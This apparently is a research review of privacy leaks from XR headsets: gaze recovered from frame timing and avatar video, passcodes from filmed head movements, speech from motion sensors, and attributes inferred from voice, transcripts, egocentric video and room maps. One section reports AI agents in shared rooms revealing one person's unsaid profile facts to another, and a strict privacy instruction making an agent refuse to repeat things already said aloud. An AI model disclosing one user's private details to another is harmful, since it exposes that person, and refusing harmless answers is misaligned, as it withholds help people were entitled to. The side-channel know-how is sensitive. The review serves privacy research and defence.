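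This stops the attack on typing, but the avatar's eyes still follow the wearer's at other times. Another participant in the call can learn little from them without knowing which windows the wearer has open. An app that has camera permission and draws the window the wearer is looking at could, in principle, match the avatar's gaze to its own content. Wang and colleagues did not test this. Android XR also gives apps an avatar video when they ask for the front camera, so the same possibility is worth testing on the Galaxy XR.

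### Gaze recovered from frame timing

With foveated rendering, the graphics processor takes longer to draw an object when the wearer looks straight at it than when it is off to one side. An app that cannot read the gaze position can usually still read how long each frame took, because developers need this to find out why a game is running slowly.

The EyeSpy attack by Maynard and colleagues exploits this difference. An app moves an object across the wearer's view from left to right. The object is completely transparent, so the wearer cannot see it, but drawing it takes a lot of computation. Frames take longest to draw when the object crosses the point of gaze, so the app can work out the horizontal position of the gaze from where the object was at that moment. A second object moving from bottom to top gives the vertical position. On a headset, the two sweeps together take about a second,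 so the attacker gets about one gaze position per second.

The attacker would be the developer of an ordinary-looking game in an app store. The game uses standard game-engine features instead of the eye-tracking interface, so a reviewer would have little reason to reject it. It records frame times and object positions during play, and the developer later works out the wearer's gaze from this data.

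Fifteen people tried the attack app on a Quest Pro, looking freely around a simple street scene for a minute. Another six used a Varjo XR-4 for 45 seconds in a scene with little more than a textured ground. The extra work affects frame times after a slight delay, which shifts the estimates. To correct for this, the researchers calculated an adjustment from all participants but one and tested it on the one left out. The attacker therefore needs no calibration data from the victim. The errors below are measured against the headset's own eye tracker.

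| Headset | Participants | Mean horizontal error (standard deviation) | Mean vertical error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quest Pro | 15 | 4.36° (5.89°) | 2.88° (3.60°) |
| Varjo XR-4 | 6 | 3.98° (4.81°) | 3.24° (4.18°) |

An error of 4.36 degrees is about 15 centimetres at a distance of two metres. Estimates that accurate can show which of two posters someone is looking at, but not which line of text. The standard deviations are larger than the means, so some estimates were far off. Maynard and colleagues describe the errors as comparable to the 2 to 3 degrees typical of VR eye trackers, which is roughly right for the vertical errors but understates the horizontal ones. They measured the errors against a headset eye tracker, which has errors of its own.

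A typical fixation lasts 200 to 300 milliseconds, so an app that gets one position per second will miss many of them. It can still find out which object holds someone's attention for several seconds. Faster displays could make the attack more precise. The two headsets ran at about 70 frames per second. In a desktop simulation using recorded eye movements, the mean horizontal error fell from 3.50 degrees at 120 frames per second to 1.19 degrees at 200. Weaker foveation makes the attack less precise. When the researchers reduced its strength to a tenth of the default for one Quest Pro user, the horizontal error rose from 2.83 to 9.27 degrees. Weaker foveation also saves less computation.

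Participants' ratings of visual quality and of strange objects in the scene did not differ significantly between sessions with and without the attack. With only 15 people, the comparison could have missed a small difference.

Maynard and colleagues did not try to infer anything about their participants from the recovered gaze. They cite earlier research on what fixations reveal, but that research did not use data this sparse and noisy.

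They also did not test the Vision Pro, because they needed headsets that let them record the true gaze for comparison. This is a serious gap, since the attack would matter most there. According to their comparison of platforms, an app on the Quest Pro or Galaxy XR needs the wearer's consent to use eye-tracked foveated rendering. If the wearer refuses, the app has no gaze-dependent frame times to measure. Varjo's headset gives apps the gaze stream directly, so they don't need the attack. Of the four, only the Vision Pro withholds gaze from apps while using it for foveated rendering without asking for consent in each app. Apps on it can also read performance data, so the attack might well work. But its graphics system may respond differently, and an attacker could not use recorded gaze to calibrate the method, though they might ask volunteers to look at marked points instead.

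Varjo told the researchers that the attack did not fit its threat model, because its customers are businesses and research groups that know the headset can record gaze and are advised to run only vetted software on an isolated computer. Meta did not respond to the researchers' report.

The sweeps also change the pattern of frame times, which makes the attack detectable. Maynard and colleagues built two detectors that examine short stretches of performance data, using the amount of variation and the share of frames far from the average. The first was trained on labelled normal and attacked sessions and reached an F1 score of about 0.93 on the desktop system. The second, which sorts unlabelled stretches into two groups, initially scored about 0.80. After examining its mistakes, the researchers changed the definition of an outlying frame, and its score rose to 0.99. With the same settings, it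 also scored 0.99 on headset data when given at least a second of data.

These scores probably overstate how well the detectors would work in an app store. The headset data contained few stretches without an attack, and even a poor detector can get a high F1 on such data. The test scenes were also simple. Frame times in a commercial game can jump when a new area loads or many characters appear, and the researchers did not measure how often this would cause false alarms. They acknowledge that an attacker could also vary the timing and path of the sweeps to avoid a regular pattern.

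### Passcodes recovered from head movements

The Vision Pro asks for its passcode after a restart or a long period of inactivity, even if the wearer normally unlocks it with an iris scan. Bystanders cannot see the keypad, but they can see the wearer's head and the pinch that confirms each digit. People usually turn their head slightly, and largely involuntarily, when they look at something new. In a study of monkeys, a new visual target activated the neck muscles within about 55 to 95 milliseconds, even when the researchers held the head still.

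*GAZELEAK* (Heo, Lee and Kim, 2026) tested whether these movements give away a six-digit passcode. The attacker films the wearer with a phone or gets footage from a security camera, and has no access to the headset's software. Six visible pinches, one for each digit, divide the recording into five movements from one digit to the next. For each movement, software tracks points on the head and headset, measures how far they shift and estimates the corresponding move on the keypad, such as one key right and two down. It then ranks all one million possible codes by how well they fit the five moves. The researchers count an attack as successful if the correct code is among the first ten, because the Vision Pro allows up to ten failed attempts.

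The only participants were the three researchers, who each entered six test codes five times while a camera filmed from the front. In the more realistic version of the test, the software learned from the other two people and combined all five recordings of each code. It ranked 10 of the 18 codes among its top ten guesses, including all six of the first participant's codes, four of the second's and none of the third's. The third participant's codes had a median rank of 12,786, which is much better than the 500,000 expected by chance but still far too low on the list to unlock the device.

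An attacker who films someone only once would do worse. Heo and colleagues tested the effect of having fewer recordings, using an easier setup in which the software had already learned from labelled movements of the victim. With a single recording, the median rank was 2 for the first participant, 174 for the second and 251,507 for the third. The attack still worked with 540p video and, in a separate test, with video at six frames per second.

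The attack was tested on three people who knew what the camera was meant to detect, so the results are a poor basis for estimating how often it would work on the public. The participants may have kept their heads unusually still or moved them more than usual. The third participant reported often looking up at the code displayed above the keypad, adding head movements unrelated to the next digit, so this person may not be naturally harder to attack. The researchers also compared several designs of their software using recordings of the same three people, so the design they chose may work better on them than on other people.

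The choice of codes also helped. The software scores movements between keys, so it cannot distinguish codes that trace the same path in different places. The code 121212 has the same path as 232323 and four others, but none of the 18 test codes had this problem. Even a correct code is useful only to someone who also gets hold of the headset. Heo and colleagues have reported their findings to Apple, but software can't stop a person's head from moving. Apple could make the keypad smaller, so that the eyes can cover it with little help from the head, or shuffle its digits, but either change would make entering a passcode harder for the wearer.

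### Estimating gaze without an eye tracker

Apps can also use head movements to estimate gaze on headsets without an eye tracker, such as the Quest 3. The simplest method is to assume that people look straight ahead. A gaze-prediction model improves on this by also using the content of the scene, because people tend to look at moving objects, strong contrasts and faces. An app has both inputs, because it draws the scene and needs the position of the head to do so.

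Developers want to predict gaze without eye tracking, both for foveated rendering on cheaper headsets and to replace gaze data that a platform restricts. Petrou, Partaourides and colleagues (2026) give Apple's restriction as one of their reasons in *Gaze Prediction in Virtual Reality Without Eye Tracking*. Their system first scores each part of the image by how likely it is to attract attention. A second model combines half a second of these scores with head movements and predicts the gaze direction for the next third of a second. They trained and tested the system on recordings of 30 people watching 360-degree videos, keeping six videos for the test.

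The model's root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 5.17 degrees, compared with 10.11 degrees for assuming that the wearer looks straight ahead. When the model predicted gaze up to a full second ahead, its advantage almost disappeared after about 600 milliseconds. The researchers converted the model to run on the Vision Pro but published processing times only for a Linux computer and a MacBook Air.

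In *GazeProphet*, Ebadulla, Mudlapur and BV (2025) report a smaller median error of 3.83 degrees for a method they call software-only. However, their model needs the wearer's ten previous gaze points as input, which a headset without an eye tracker does not have. A version of their model that used only the scene had an error of 12.41 degrees. Petrou and colleagues' error of 5.17 degrees is therefore more relevant to a device like the Quest 3.

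Petrou and colleagues averaged the squared horizontal and vertical errors instead of adding them, so their error of 5.17 degrees means that the predicted point of gaze is typically about 7.3 degrees (√2 × 5.17) from the true one. An eye tracker is much more accurate. Ebadulla and colleagues give its typical error as less than one degree, though Maynard and colleagues put it at 2 to 3 degrees in VR headsets.

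Calculated from their means and standard deviations, the EyeSpy errors on the Quest Pro come to roughly 6 degrees on the same measure, no better than the 5.17 degrees for prediction. The two experiments used different scenes and tasks, so this doesn't show which method is more accurate. A prediction model learns where people generally look, so it gives the same estimate for two people who see the same scene and move their heads in the same way. If one of them keeps glancing at an advertisement for debt relief, the prediction won't reflect those glances unless the head moves too. EyeSpy measures the individual's own eyes, however roughly, so it would be more useful for profiling even with the same average error.

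### What a gaze permission controls

Refusing an app gaze permission stops it from getting the eye tracker's measurements through the official interface, but other ways of working out gaze need different permissions or none.

| Source of the estimate | Who can use it | What refusing gaze access does |
|---|---|---|
| Avatar video | Viewers of a call or stream, and apps with camera permission | Nothing, because camera permission controls the video |
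| Frame timing | The app that is running | Blocks it if foveated rendering needs the same consent |
| Outside video of the head | Anyone who can film the wearer | Nothing |
| Head movement and scene content | The app that is running | Nothing |

The permission still matters. The gaze recognition systems described in the previous section used continuous recordings from an eye tracker. Frame timing gives only one rough position per second, which loses the fast movements that help to distinguish people, and a prediction model mostly reproduces what an average viewer would do. On current evidence, refusing access protects a wearer well against an app that wants a precise gaze signature, but less well against one that only wants to know roughly what held the wearer's attention.

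Apple does not let wearers share their gaze stream with apps, so nobody can persuade them to. But a platform that uses gaze for its own features can keep it from apps only if those features don't reveal it. Apple closed one such leak by hiding the avatar while the wearer types. Whether frame timing on the Vision Pro also leaks gaze has not been tested.

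## What do voice features reveal, and can speech leak without the microphone?

A recording of someone talking to a headset contains the sound of their voice, their words, and any background sounds, such as a television or another person in the room. Speech recognition keeps only the words. Researchers have tested what software can infer from each of the three, but the main tests used lectures, podcasts, chat logs and television drama, not headset recordings. Headset recordings may be just as clear, because the microphone is close to the wearer's mouth, but many people give a headset only short commands, which contain much less speech than a lecture.

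### The sound of the voice

Audio language models take sound as input and answer questions about it. In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 13 of these models about eight characteristics of the speakers in 22,064 clips, mostly from public lecture videos. They compared the answers with the speakers' biographies and other records. The table shows how often the models were right, counting refusals as wrong.

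| Characteristic | Average of nine open-source models | Average of four closed models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.9% | 65.9% | 96.4% |
| Health status | 42.9% | 40.4% | 49.6% |
| Age | 30.5% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| Social stratum | 26.6% | 25.3% | 47.2% |
| Accent | 25.9% | 28.1% | 54.1% |
| Income | 25.9% | 16.7% | 61.2% |
| Weight | 25.0% | 15.9% | 43.8% |
| Education | 14.5% | 10.5% | 58.3% |

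When the models received only transcripts of the clips, their accuracy fell below random guessing, so they were mostly using the sound and not the words. Gender was the only characteristic that most of them identified reliably. On health status, eight of the nine open-source models scored between 45.7% and 49.6%, which is no better than chance if that question had two equally common answers. On education, one model scored 58.3% and none of the others exceeded 21%. Public lectures may well be in a model's training data, so an isolated high score could reflect something other than the voice.

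The closed models scored lower partly because they refused more often. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio refused every question about weight and 94% of those about income. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 46% of the income questions and answered 35% correctly, so it was right about 64% of the time when it did answer. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) tests more recent models on clips from the same benchmark. One of them, Mimo-Audio, refused 0.13% of questions about five sensitive characteristics, but only 26% of its answers were right.

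Classifiers trained for a specific characteristic do better. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) compares such classifiers with random guesses weighted by how common each answer is. Across two test settings, the classifiers identified gender 99% of the time and accent 64% to 75% of the time, against 39% for guessing accent. The gain was smaller for profession (53% to 60%, against 42%) and age (76% to 83%, against 71%). Even rough guesses can single people out when combined. In this dataset, 38.9% of the speakers had a unique combination of gender, age, accent and profession, and 31.9% were still unique when the classifiers' guesses replaced the true values.

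The evidence on emotion and health is weaker. *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (2025) tests an attack on systems in which each device improves a speech model using its owner's recordings and sends back only the changes to the model. An attacker with the changes to OpenAI's Whisper model could tell calm speech from angry speech 83% of the time and happy speech from sad speech 75% of the time. With two other speech models, accuracy on the same comparisons was only 50% to 67%, and guessing would score about 50%. The attack also detected dysarthria, a speech impairment caused by weak or poorly controlled muscles, most reliably with Whisper. The study used small samples.

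Software has long been able to recognise a person by voiceprint, a numerical description of the voice that some privacy laws specifically protect. A platform could try to avoid sharing voiceprints by giving apps only an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a sound. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) found that embeddings designed to recognise sounds in general still carried information about the speaker's identity and gender. Of the models tested, CLAP's embeddings revealed the most about who was speaking and YAMNet's the least, so a platform would have to test the model it chose.

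### The words

Transcription removes the sound of the voice, but people also differ in vocabulary and phrasing. *SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could tell from podcast transcripts that two pieces of speech came from the same person. The models compared about 200 words with 20 other utterances. When the pieces came from different episodes, the two strongest models had equal error rates of 25.3% to 28.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

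At that error rate, comparing one transcript with those of 1,000 strangers would produce more than 250 false matches. Words alone are much worse than gaze for finding a person in a crowd, but they could support a suspicion that two accounts belong to the same person. Some of the signal came from the topic, since the error rates rose to 32.2% and 34.5% when both pieces came from the same episode. The same two models could tell from transcripts whether two speakers were of the same sex somewhat better than chance (error rates of 37.7% and 42.0%), but did little better than guessing on age.

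Shortening the sample to 50 words weakened the strongest models most. A single voice command is usually shorter than 50 words, so it would reveal little about who is speaking. A company that keeps a year of commands under one account has far more text to analyze.

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed the messages in which people described themselves. From the remaining messages, an open-weight language model inferred each person's country with an F1 score of 0.86, gender with 0.76 and age group with 0.51. Most of the information about country and gender was already in the first 5% of a history. People typed these messages and may speak to a headset differently.

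The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to assume that people who discussed technical topics were men and that people who spoke fluent English were American. As a result, it classified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistani users as from another country, and it failed to identify anyone aged 45 or over. An advertiser using such a model would therefore profile some people correctly and others incorrectly.

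Sensitive conversations can reveal much more. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal characteristics, including demographic and clinical ones, from one conversation. This was the most extreme case in the study, but it came from an ordinary exchange, without any trick to make the person reveal more.

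### Other people and the room

A microphone also records bystanders who never agreed to be recorded. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) lists leaks about background speakers, locations and surrounding conversations as a category of privacy risk. Few studies have measured this risk. In December 2025, *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (2025) reported no known earlier work that had systematically tested how audio models handle bystanders' speech.

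Background sounds, such as a crying baby or workshop machinery, can also reveal something about the wearer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Man Behind the Sound*, built a system to infer 12 characteristics, including habits, occupation and marital status, from speech and other sounds. An audio model analyzes the recording, while a language model generates follow-up questions for it and checks its reasoning. The system was more accurate than an audio model alone, by 9.8% to 40.7%.

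Some of the recordings came from television dramas, with the characters' details used as the correct answers. Actors play an occupation or social class so that viewers will recognise it, and sound editors choose background noises to fit the scene. Recordings from real homes contain fewer deliberate clues, so the drama results probably overstate what the system could learn from a headset.

### One request to Meta's assistant on a Quest

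Suppose a Quest owner says, "Hey Meta, remind me to buy insulin." The headset responds to the wake word, or to the wearer holding down the grip button on the right controller. Under Meta's (2025) privacy notice, which took effect on 17 October 2025, the company converts the recording into text and collects related data, such as the headset's hardware version and the length of the audio. Meta counts background sound during the exchange as part of the conversation.

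What Meta keeps depends on one setting, which controls the storage of voice recordings:

| Data | What Meta uses it for | How long Meta keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Answering the request and, by default, improving products and training AI | Up to a year |
| Recording, if storage is off | Answering the request | Deleted immediately after processing |
| Recording, if the wearer turns storage on | Also improving products and training AI, with human review | Up to a year |
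| Accidental activation that Meta detects | The notice names no separate use | Deleted within 90 days of detection |

The wearer can use an activity log to delete stored recordings and transcripts sooner, but the notice describes no setting that stops Meta from storing transcripts. If the wearer turns off recording storage, earlier recordings remain for up to a year unless the wearer deletes them.

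The 90-day limit starts when Meta detects an accidental activation, not when it happens. Meta can keep an accidental recording for up to a year if storage is on and its systems mistake the recording for a real request. Unprompted recording has also led to lawsuits against makers of voice assistants.

Meta's trained staff can review stored recordings and transcripts. The company changes the pitch of recordings before staff hear them, which makes voices harder to recognise. The words stay the same, so a reviewer would still hear someone mention insulin.

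The request also suggests that the wearer, or someone close to them, has diabetes. Meta does not say in the notice whether it draws or stores such conclusions, whether it estimates age, mood or health from a recording before deleting it, or whether deleting a transcript also deletes anything inferred from it. Meta's eye-tracking notice does not address inferences either. These omissions do not show that Meta makes such inferences, and its other policies may cover them.

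Wearers would probably want to know who receives these conclusions. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a model had made from their chats. Participants were more curious than distressed, although most found at least one inference uncomfortable. They were much less comfortable with advertisers and other companies' apps using the inferences than with the chatbot's provider using them.

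On Samsung's Galaxy XR, the wearer's choice of assistant determines which company handles a request. Samsung has said it does not train AI on audio from its new glasses, which is stricter than Meta's default for the Quest, which allows training on transcripts. But Samsung's statement did not cover headsets, and it did not make clear whether "audio" included transcripts.

### Speech recovered from motion sensors

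An app without microphone access may still pick up some speech through the headset's motion sensors. VR apps need the accelerometer and gyroscope, which measure movement and rotation, to follow the wearer's head. Ni, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When VR Meets BCI*, report that the main VR development kits still place no restrictions on these readings. They cite an earlier finding that almost 42% of apps from the Quest store collected motion data without declaring a permission request.

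*Face-Mic*, a 2021 MobiCom paper by Shi, Xu and colleagues, was the first to use a headset's motion sensors to eavesdrop on its wearer. A headset presses against the face, so it moves slightly when the wearer talks. The facial muscles mainly cause movements below 100 hertz (cycles per second), and the vocal cords send faster vibrations through the skull.

The researchers tested 45 people on an Oculus Quest, an HTC Vive Pro and two cardboard headsets holding phones. Each person said 11 digit words ("zero" to "nine", plus "oh") and 20 other words, ten times each. Software removed the larger body movements, and a neural network then chose the most likely word from the list. The table shows how often its first choice was right on the two dedicated headsets.

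| What the attacker has | Quest, digits | Quest, words | Vive Pro, digits | Vive Pro, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data labelled with what the victim said | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Unlabelled sensor data from the victim | 54% | 48% | 44% | 39% |
| No data from the victim beforehand | 44% | 40% | 33% | 30% |
| Random guess | 9.1% | 5% | 9.1% | 5% |

The results above 99% show what is possible under ideal conditions. The researchers split the recordings at random into training and test data, so the network was trained on the same person saying the same words, probably in the same session. An ordinary malicious app would get results closer to those in the third row, and it would still be choosing from a short list. The Quest was also connected to a Windows PC during the tests.

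The system identified the speaker from the same vibrations more than 97% of the time on the Quest and 93% on the Vive Pro, in tests with only 15 and 10 people respectively. Without any labelled data from the victim, it recognised gender more than 85% of the time on both headsets. The Vive Pro result is less impressive than it sounds, because eight of the ten participants were men and always answering "man" would be right 80% of the time.

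*Beyond the Voice* (Ineza, Ullah and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that speech movements differ from person to person. The researchers fastened motion sensors to the chin and jaw straps of a helmet and recorded 43 people talking freely. The median equal error rate for verifying a speaker was 1% or lower, even when participants were walking or using stairs. However, the jaw moves much more during speech than the part of the face under a headset.

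Cayir, Aburas and colleagues recovered the sound played by the headset's speakers instead of the wearer's voice (*Speak Up, I'm Listening*, NDSS security conference, 2025). The victim could be the other person on a call, such as a bank customer reading out a card number to an employee wearing a headset. It could also be the wearer, if a voice assistant repeats a number aloud.

The speakers shake the headset slightly, and an app running in the background records this through the accelerometer about 1,000 times a second. A sensor can capture frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, here 500 hertz, so the app gets only the lowest part of speech, which extends to about 5,000 hertz. The researchers' software removes everything below 20 hertz, where most head movement lies, and turns the remaining signal into images of how its frequencies change over time. A neural network then matches the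 images to digits.

The researchers played recordings of people saying digits through a Quest 2 while volunteers wore it and moved freely. At full volume, the network identified 85.6% of single digits if its training data included the victim's voice and 71.5% if not. Adding 80 computer-generated voices to the training data raised the second figure to 82%, so the attacker doesn't need recordings of the victim. The results depended heavily on volume:

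| Headset volume | Victim's voice in the training data | Victim's voice not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86% | 71% |
| 75% | 78% | 62% |
| 50% | 63% | 52% |
| 25% | 21% | 20% |

At a quarter of full volume, the network was only about twice as accurate as guessing among ten digits. Wearing separate earphones should defeat the attack, because the headset's speakers would be silent. The attack was slightly more accurate on the newer Quest 3, at 89%, which the researchers attribute to its louder speakers and the shorter distance between the speakers and the sensors.

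Cayir and colleagues also report 62% accuracy for 16-digit sequences such as card numbers, and up to 76% elsewhere in the same paper. Both figures probably describe the share of digits recovered, rather than how often the whole number was right. If the network gets each digit right 85.6% of the time and its errors are independent, it would get all 16 right in about 8% of attempts (0.856¹⁶). Getting all 16 right 62% of the time would require about 97% accuracy on each digit. Recovering only some of the digits would still help an attacker who had part of the number from another source.

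Both attacks pick from a short list of digits or words, so neither shows that an app could transcribe ordinary conversation from motion data. An app could plausibly detect a few chosen words or recognise who is wearing the headset. In a later overview, *Your Headset Is Listening*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on Face-Mic, say the vibrations could also leak physiological information.

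### AI characters that hold profiles of several people

Developers are also placing AI characters in shared virtual rooms. A character without a wake word has to process everything people say nearby to decide when to answer. It may also keep a profile of each person and could reveal information about one person to another.

In October 2026, Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki tested this in *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* They wrote profiles for 80 fictional people, paired them in 40 conversations and added an AI agent to each conversation. The conversations were in text, and the agent sometimes received a line describing where each person stood and which way they faced. Each profile contained eight facts, four that came up in the conversation and four that appeared only in the profile.

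In 120 turns, one person asked the agent about the other. In one example, Xenia asked how Astrid liked to spend her time. The agent, running on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6, replied that Astrid worked long hours on a farm and watched television shows, neither of which Astrid had mentioned.

Qwen 3.6 disclosed at least one unsaid fact in 3.3% of its answers when it had only the questioner's profile and in 45.3% when it had both profiles. For Mistral Small 3.2, the share rose from 1.4% to 25.9%. Access to both profiles also made the answers more useful. The share of Qwen's answers that contained a fact about the right person rose from 14.5% to 56.2%, and the share that mistakenly used only the questioner's own facts fell from 29.8% to 6.5%.

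The researchers then gave Qwen privacy instructions. They separated the 80 questions about facts found only in the profile from 40 questions about facts the person had already mentioned. The first group measures how much the agent disclosed, and the second measures how many harmless answers the instructions prevented.

| Instruction | Disclosed an unsaid fact | Answered about a fact already mentioned |
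|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 75.0% |
| Use only what the person has said aloud | 24.4% | 61.5% |
| Treat profiles as confidential, and say you don't know if asked about something unsaid | 8.8% | 20.5% |

The milder instruction halved disclosure. It also reduced harmless answers, but the difference was not statistically significant with only about 40 questions. The strict instruction cut disclosure much further but made the agent far less useful. On 22 questions, the agent refused to repeat something the other person had already said in the conversation.

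These percentages apply to one model with 27 billion parameters, which the researchers chose because it fits on a single graphics card. They say their models are not meant to represent the most capable ones, which may follow such instructions better. The unsaid facts were not necessarily private, since many people would not mind others knowing that they watch television. An automated judge identified the disclosures, and human reviewers agreed with 91% of a sample of its judgements.

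Instead of relying on instructions, a developer could withhold the other person's profile from the agent, which cannot repeat what it has never received. With no profiles, Qwen still matched an unsaid fact in 5.4% of its answers, which must have been coincidence. The 8.8% left under the strict instruction is not far above that, though the two figures come from slightly different sets of questions. But an agent without profiles gave a fact about the right person only 12.6% of the time.

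The agents also misjudged when someone was talking to them. A third model, Nemotron 3, replied to 61.9% of remarks clearly meant for the other person. For ambiguous remarks, telling Qwen which way the speaker faced raised its accuracy from 56.0% to 99.5% when the speaker faced the person or agent they were addressing, but lowered it from 55.0% to 9.2% when the speaker faced the other way. Someone who glances at an AI character while making a private remark to a friend may therefore get an answer from the character.

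## What can a model learn from the outward-facing cameras?

The outward-facing cameras of headsets and smart glasses film the wearer's hands, the rooms they move through and the people they meet, but not the wearer's face. Researchers have tested what software can infer from the resulting video, 3D maps and still images.

### The person behind the camera

*EgoPrivacy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much first-person video reveals about the wearer of the camera, using seven tasks. In three, a model must predict the wearer's gender, race and age group. In two, it must find other clips of the same wearer, either in first-person video or in third-person footage, which shows the wearer from outside. In the last two, it must identify where the wearer recorded the video and which third-person clip shows the same moment.

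The videos came from two existing collections that pair first-person and third-person recordings of the same activity. Ego-Exo4D supplied 5,625 clips of more than 800 people in 131 places, and Charades-Ego supplied 4,000 clips of 112 people doing everyday things at home. Many participants had not stated their gender, race or age, so the researchers paid online workers to judge all three from the third-person footage. The answers treated as correct are therefore the workers' impressions of how each person looked.

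The researchers compared ready-made models that anyone can download with models they trained further on part of Ego-Exo4D. They also tested an attack that uses third-person footage as well as the first-person video. Software searches the third-person footage for people who might be the wearer, classifies them, and combines those guesses with the one from the first-person video. The third-person footage might come from security cameras near where someone filmed a video that they then posted online.

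The table shows the best accuracy on Ego-Exo4D in each column, so the figures in a row may come from different models. The baseline is a guess based on how common each group is.

| Characteristic | Baseline | Ready-made model | Trained model | With matched third-person footage | Third-person video of the wearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 60.7% | 73.2% | 71.8% | 79.5% | 91.6% |
| Race (three groups) | 54.2% | 65.4% | 72.0% | 75.6% | 75.2% |
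| Age (three groups) | 79.5% | 79.6% | 80.7% | 81.9% | 82.5% |

The models could infer something about gender and race from first-person video, but almost nothing about age. On age, three of the four trained models scored 79.73%, and all four scored 29.70% on the Charades-Ego home videos, as would be expected if every model gave the same answer for every clip.

Training on one collection did not help much with the other. The best trained model's accuracy on gender fell from 71.8% to 56.3% on the home videos. On the same videos, the largest ready-made model was 73.7% accurate on gender and 66.6% accurate on race, so an attacker with no training data could do better than one who trained a model on data from a different collection.

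Adding third-person footage helped even when the software found the wrong person. Its first match was the wearer only about half the time, but the match shared the wearer's gender 82% of the time and race 83% of the time. Weaker models gained the most, with one improving from 63.9% to 79.0% on gender.

On the other four tasks, ready-made models did badly and trained models did well:

| Task | Ready-made model | Trained model | Trained model, home videos |
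|---|---|---|---|
| Find another first-person clip by the same wearer | 4.9% | 81.3% | 72.5% |
| Find the wearer in third-person footage | 7.3% | 50.3% | 45.3% |
| Find another clip from the same place | 28.6% | 89.2% | Not tested |
| Find the same moment in third-person footage | 2.0% | 15.4% | 12.7% |

These figures show how often the software's first choice was right. Random guessing would find the wearer 0.57% of the time and the right moment 0.09% of the time. Li and colleagues state in the abstract that ready-made models can recover identity, scene, gender and race with 70% to 80% accuracy, but their results support this only for gender. They acknowledge in the body of the paper that identity and place were largely safe from an attacker who has no training data.

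The 72.5% for recognising a wearer in the home videos probably partly reflects the surroundings. Charades-Ego participants filmed themselves at home, so two clips by one person usually show the same house. A model could match the clips by recognising the house, without learning anything about the person.

It is also unclear which details reveal gender and race. When the researchers examined one model's attention, the wearer's hands stood out. But a separate classifier that looked only at hands identified gender correctly just 45% of the time, worse than chance, so either that classifier performed poorly on this footage or the models also used other cues. Longer recordings would add little, because accuracy stopped improving at about 8 to 16 frames per clip.

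Trained models are a better guide to what a determined company could do, and training data is becoming easier to get. *Who Is Ego?* (2026) introduces 1.16 million pairs of first-person and third-person images for teaching software to pick out the camera wearer. The pairs cover 12 types of wearer, including robot arms and vehicles, and in some the wearer is out of sight. Designers of smart glasses have also begun to treat inference from the glasses' data as an attack. *SAGE* (2026) describes glasses that do some of the processing themselves and send the rest to a server in protected form, and it tests whether an attacker could still infer characteristics from the data sent.

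### What a room map reveals without pictures

A headset's 3D map of a room starts as a list of coordinates for points on the walls, floor and furniture. A scene-understanding model then groups the points into objects and surfaces and labels each one, for example as a bed, a sink or a wall.

The labels make a map searchable. *SemanticXR* (2026) describes a prototype in which a Quest 3 streams colour images, depth data and its own position to a server, which builds a map of the objects in the room. The wearer asks for an object aloud, and the headset highlights it. Here the server has both the pictures and the map. But an app that only places a virtual lamp on a real table can work from the map alone, and a platform can share the map without sharing the pictures.

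In *LocIn*, Farrukh, Mohamed and colleagues (2023) tested whether an app could identify the type of room from such a map, without colour. Their model reduces each map to 4,096 points, detects objects and surfaces, and then classifies the room, for example as a bedroom or an office. They tested it only on rooms that were not in its training data.

| Device that made the maps | Rooms | Room types | Correct |
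|---|---|---|---|
| iPad Air 2 with a depth sensor | 707 | 13 | 81.6% |
| iPad Pro with a laser scanner | 1,661 | 9 | 85.6% |
| HoloLens 2 headset | 20 | 5 | 85% |

Farrukh and colleagues also give the HoloLens result as 80% in one place, but only 85% is consistent with their overall average of 84.1%. With 20 rooms, either figure is imprecise, because each room accounts for 5 percentage points.

Objects helped the model identify a room far more than the room's shape did. A version that did not learn to detect objects or surfaces was right only 57% to 59% of the time. On the iPad Air maps, the full model identified 95% of bathrooms and kitchens, which contain distinctive objects, but only 40% of hallways. Its accuracy was still 69% when the map covered half the room, and above 70% when the researchers reduced a complete map to 512 points.

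The labelled objects could be more sensitive than the room type. Farrukh and colleagues suggest that handles near a toilet or a wheelchair in a bedroom could reveal a disability, the number of beds could show family size, and appliances could hint at income. They also warn that someone who knows a person is at the office could burgle their home. They did not test any of these conclusions.

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment on a Quest 3 or Vision Pro, and the results may not carry over directly. A model trained on the iPad Pro's laser scans was right only 45% of the time on the HoloLens maps, because the two devices measure distance differently and produce points of different density. An attacker would probably need to train the model on maps from a similar sensor. This is only a modest obstacle for a developer, who knows which headset the app runs on and can buy one.

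A map can also show that two sessions took place in the same room. *Conservative Plane Releasing for Spatial Privacy Protection in Mixed Reality* (de Guzman, Thilakarathna and Seneviratne, 2020) considers an attacker who already has maps of places a person has visited and wants to know which one the person is in now. One possible defence is to give apps only flat surfaces, or planes, instead of the detailed map. In tests with HoloLens data, this was not enough to hide the place, so the researchers also limited how many planes an app received as the wearer moved around. With no more than 11 planes, the attacker could still identify the place up to half the time.

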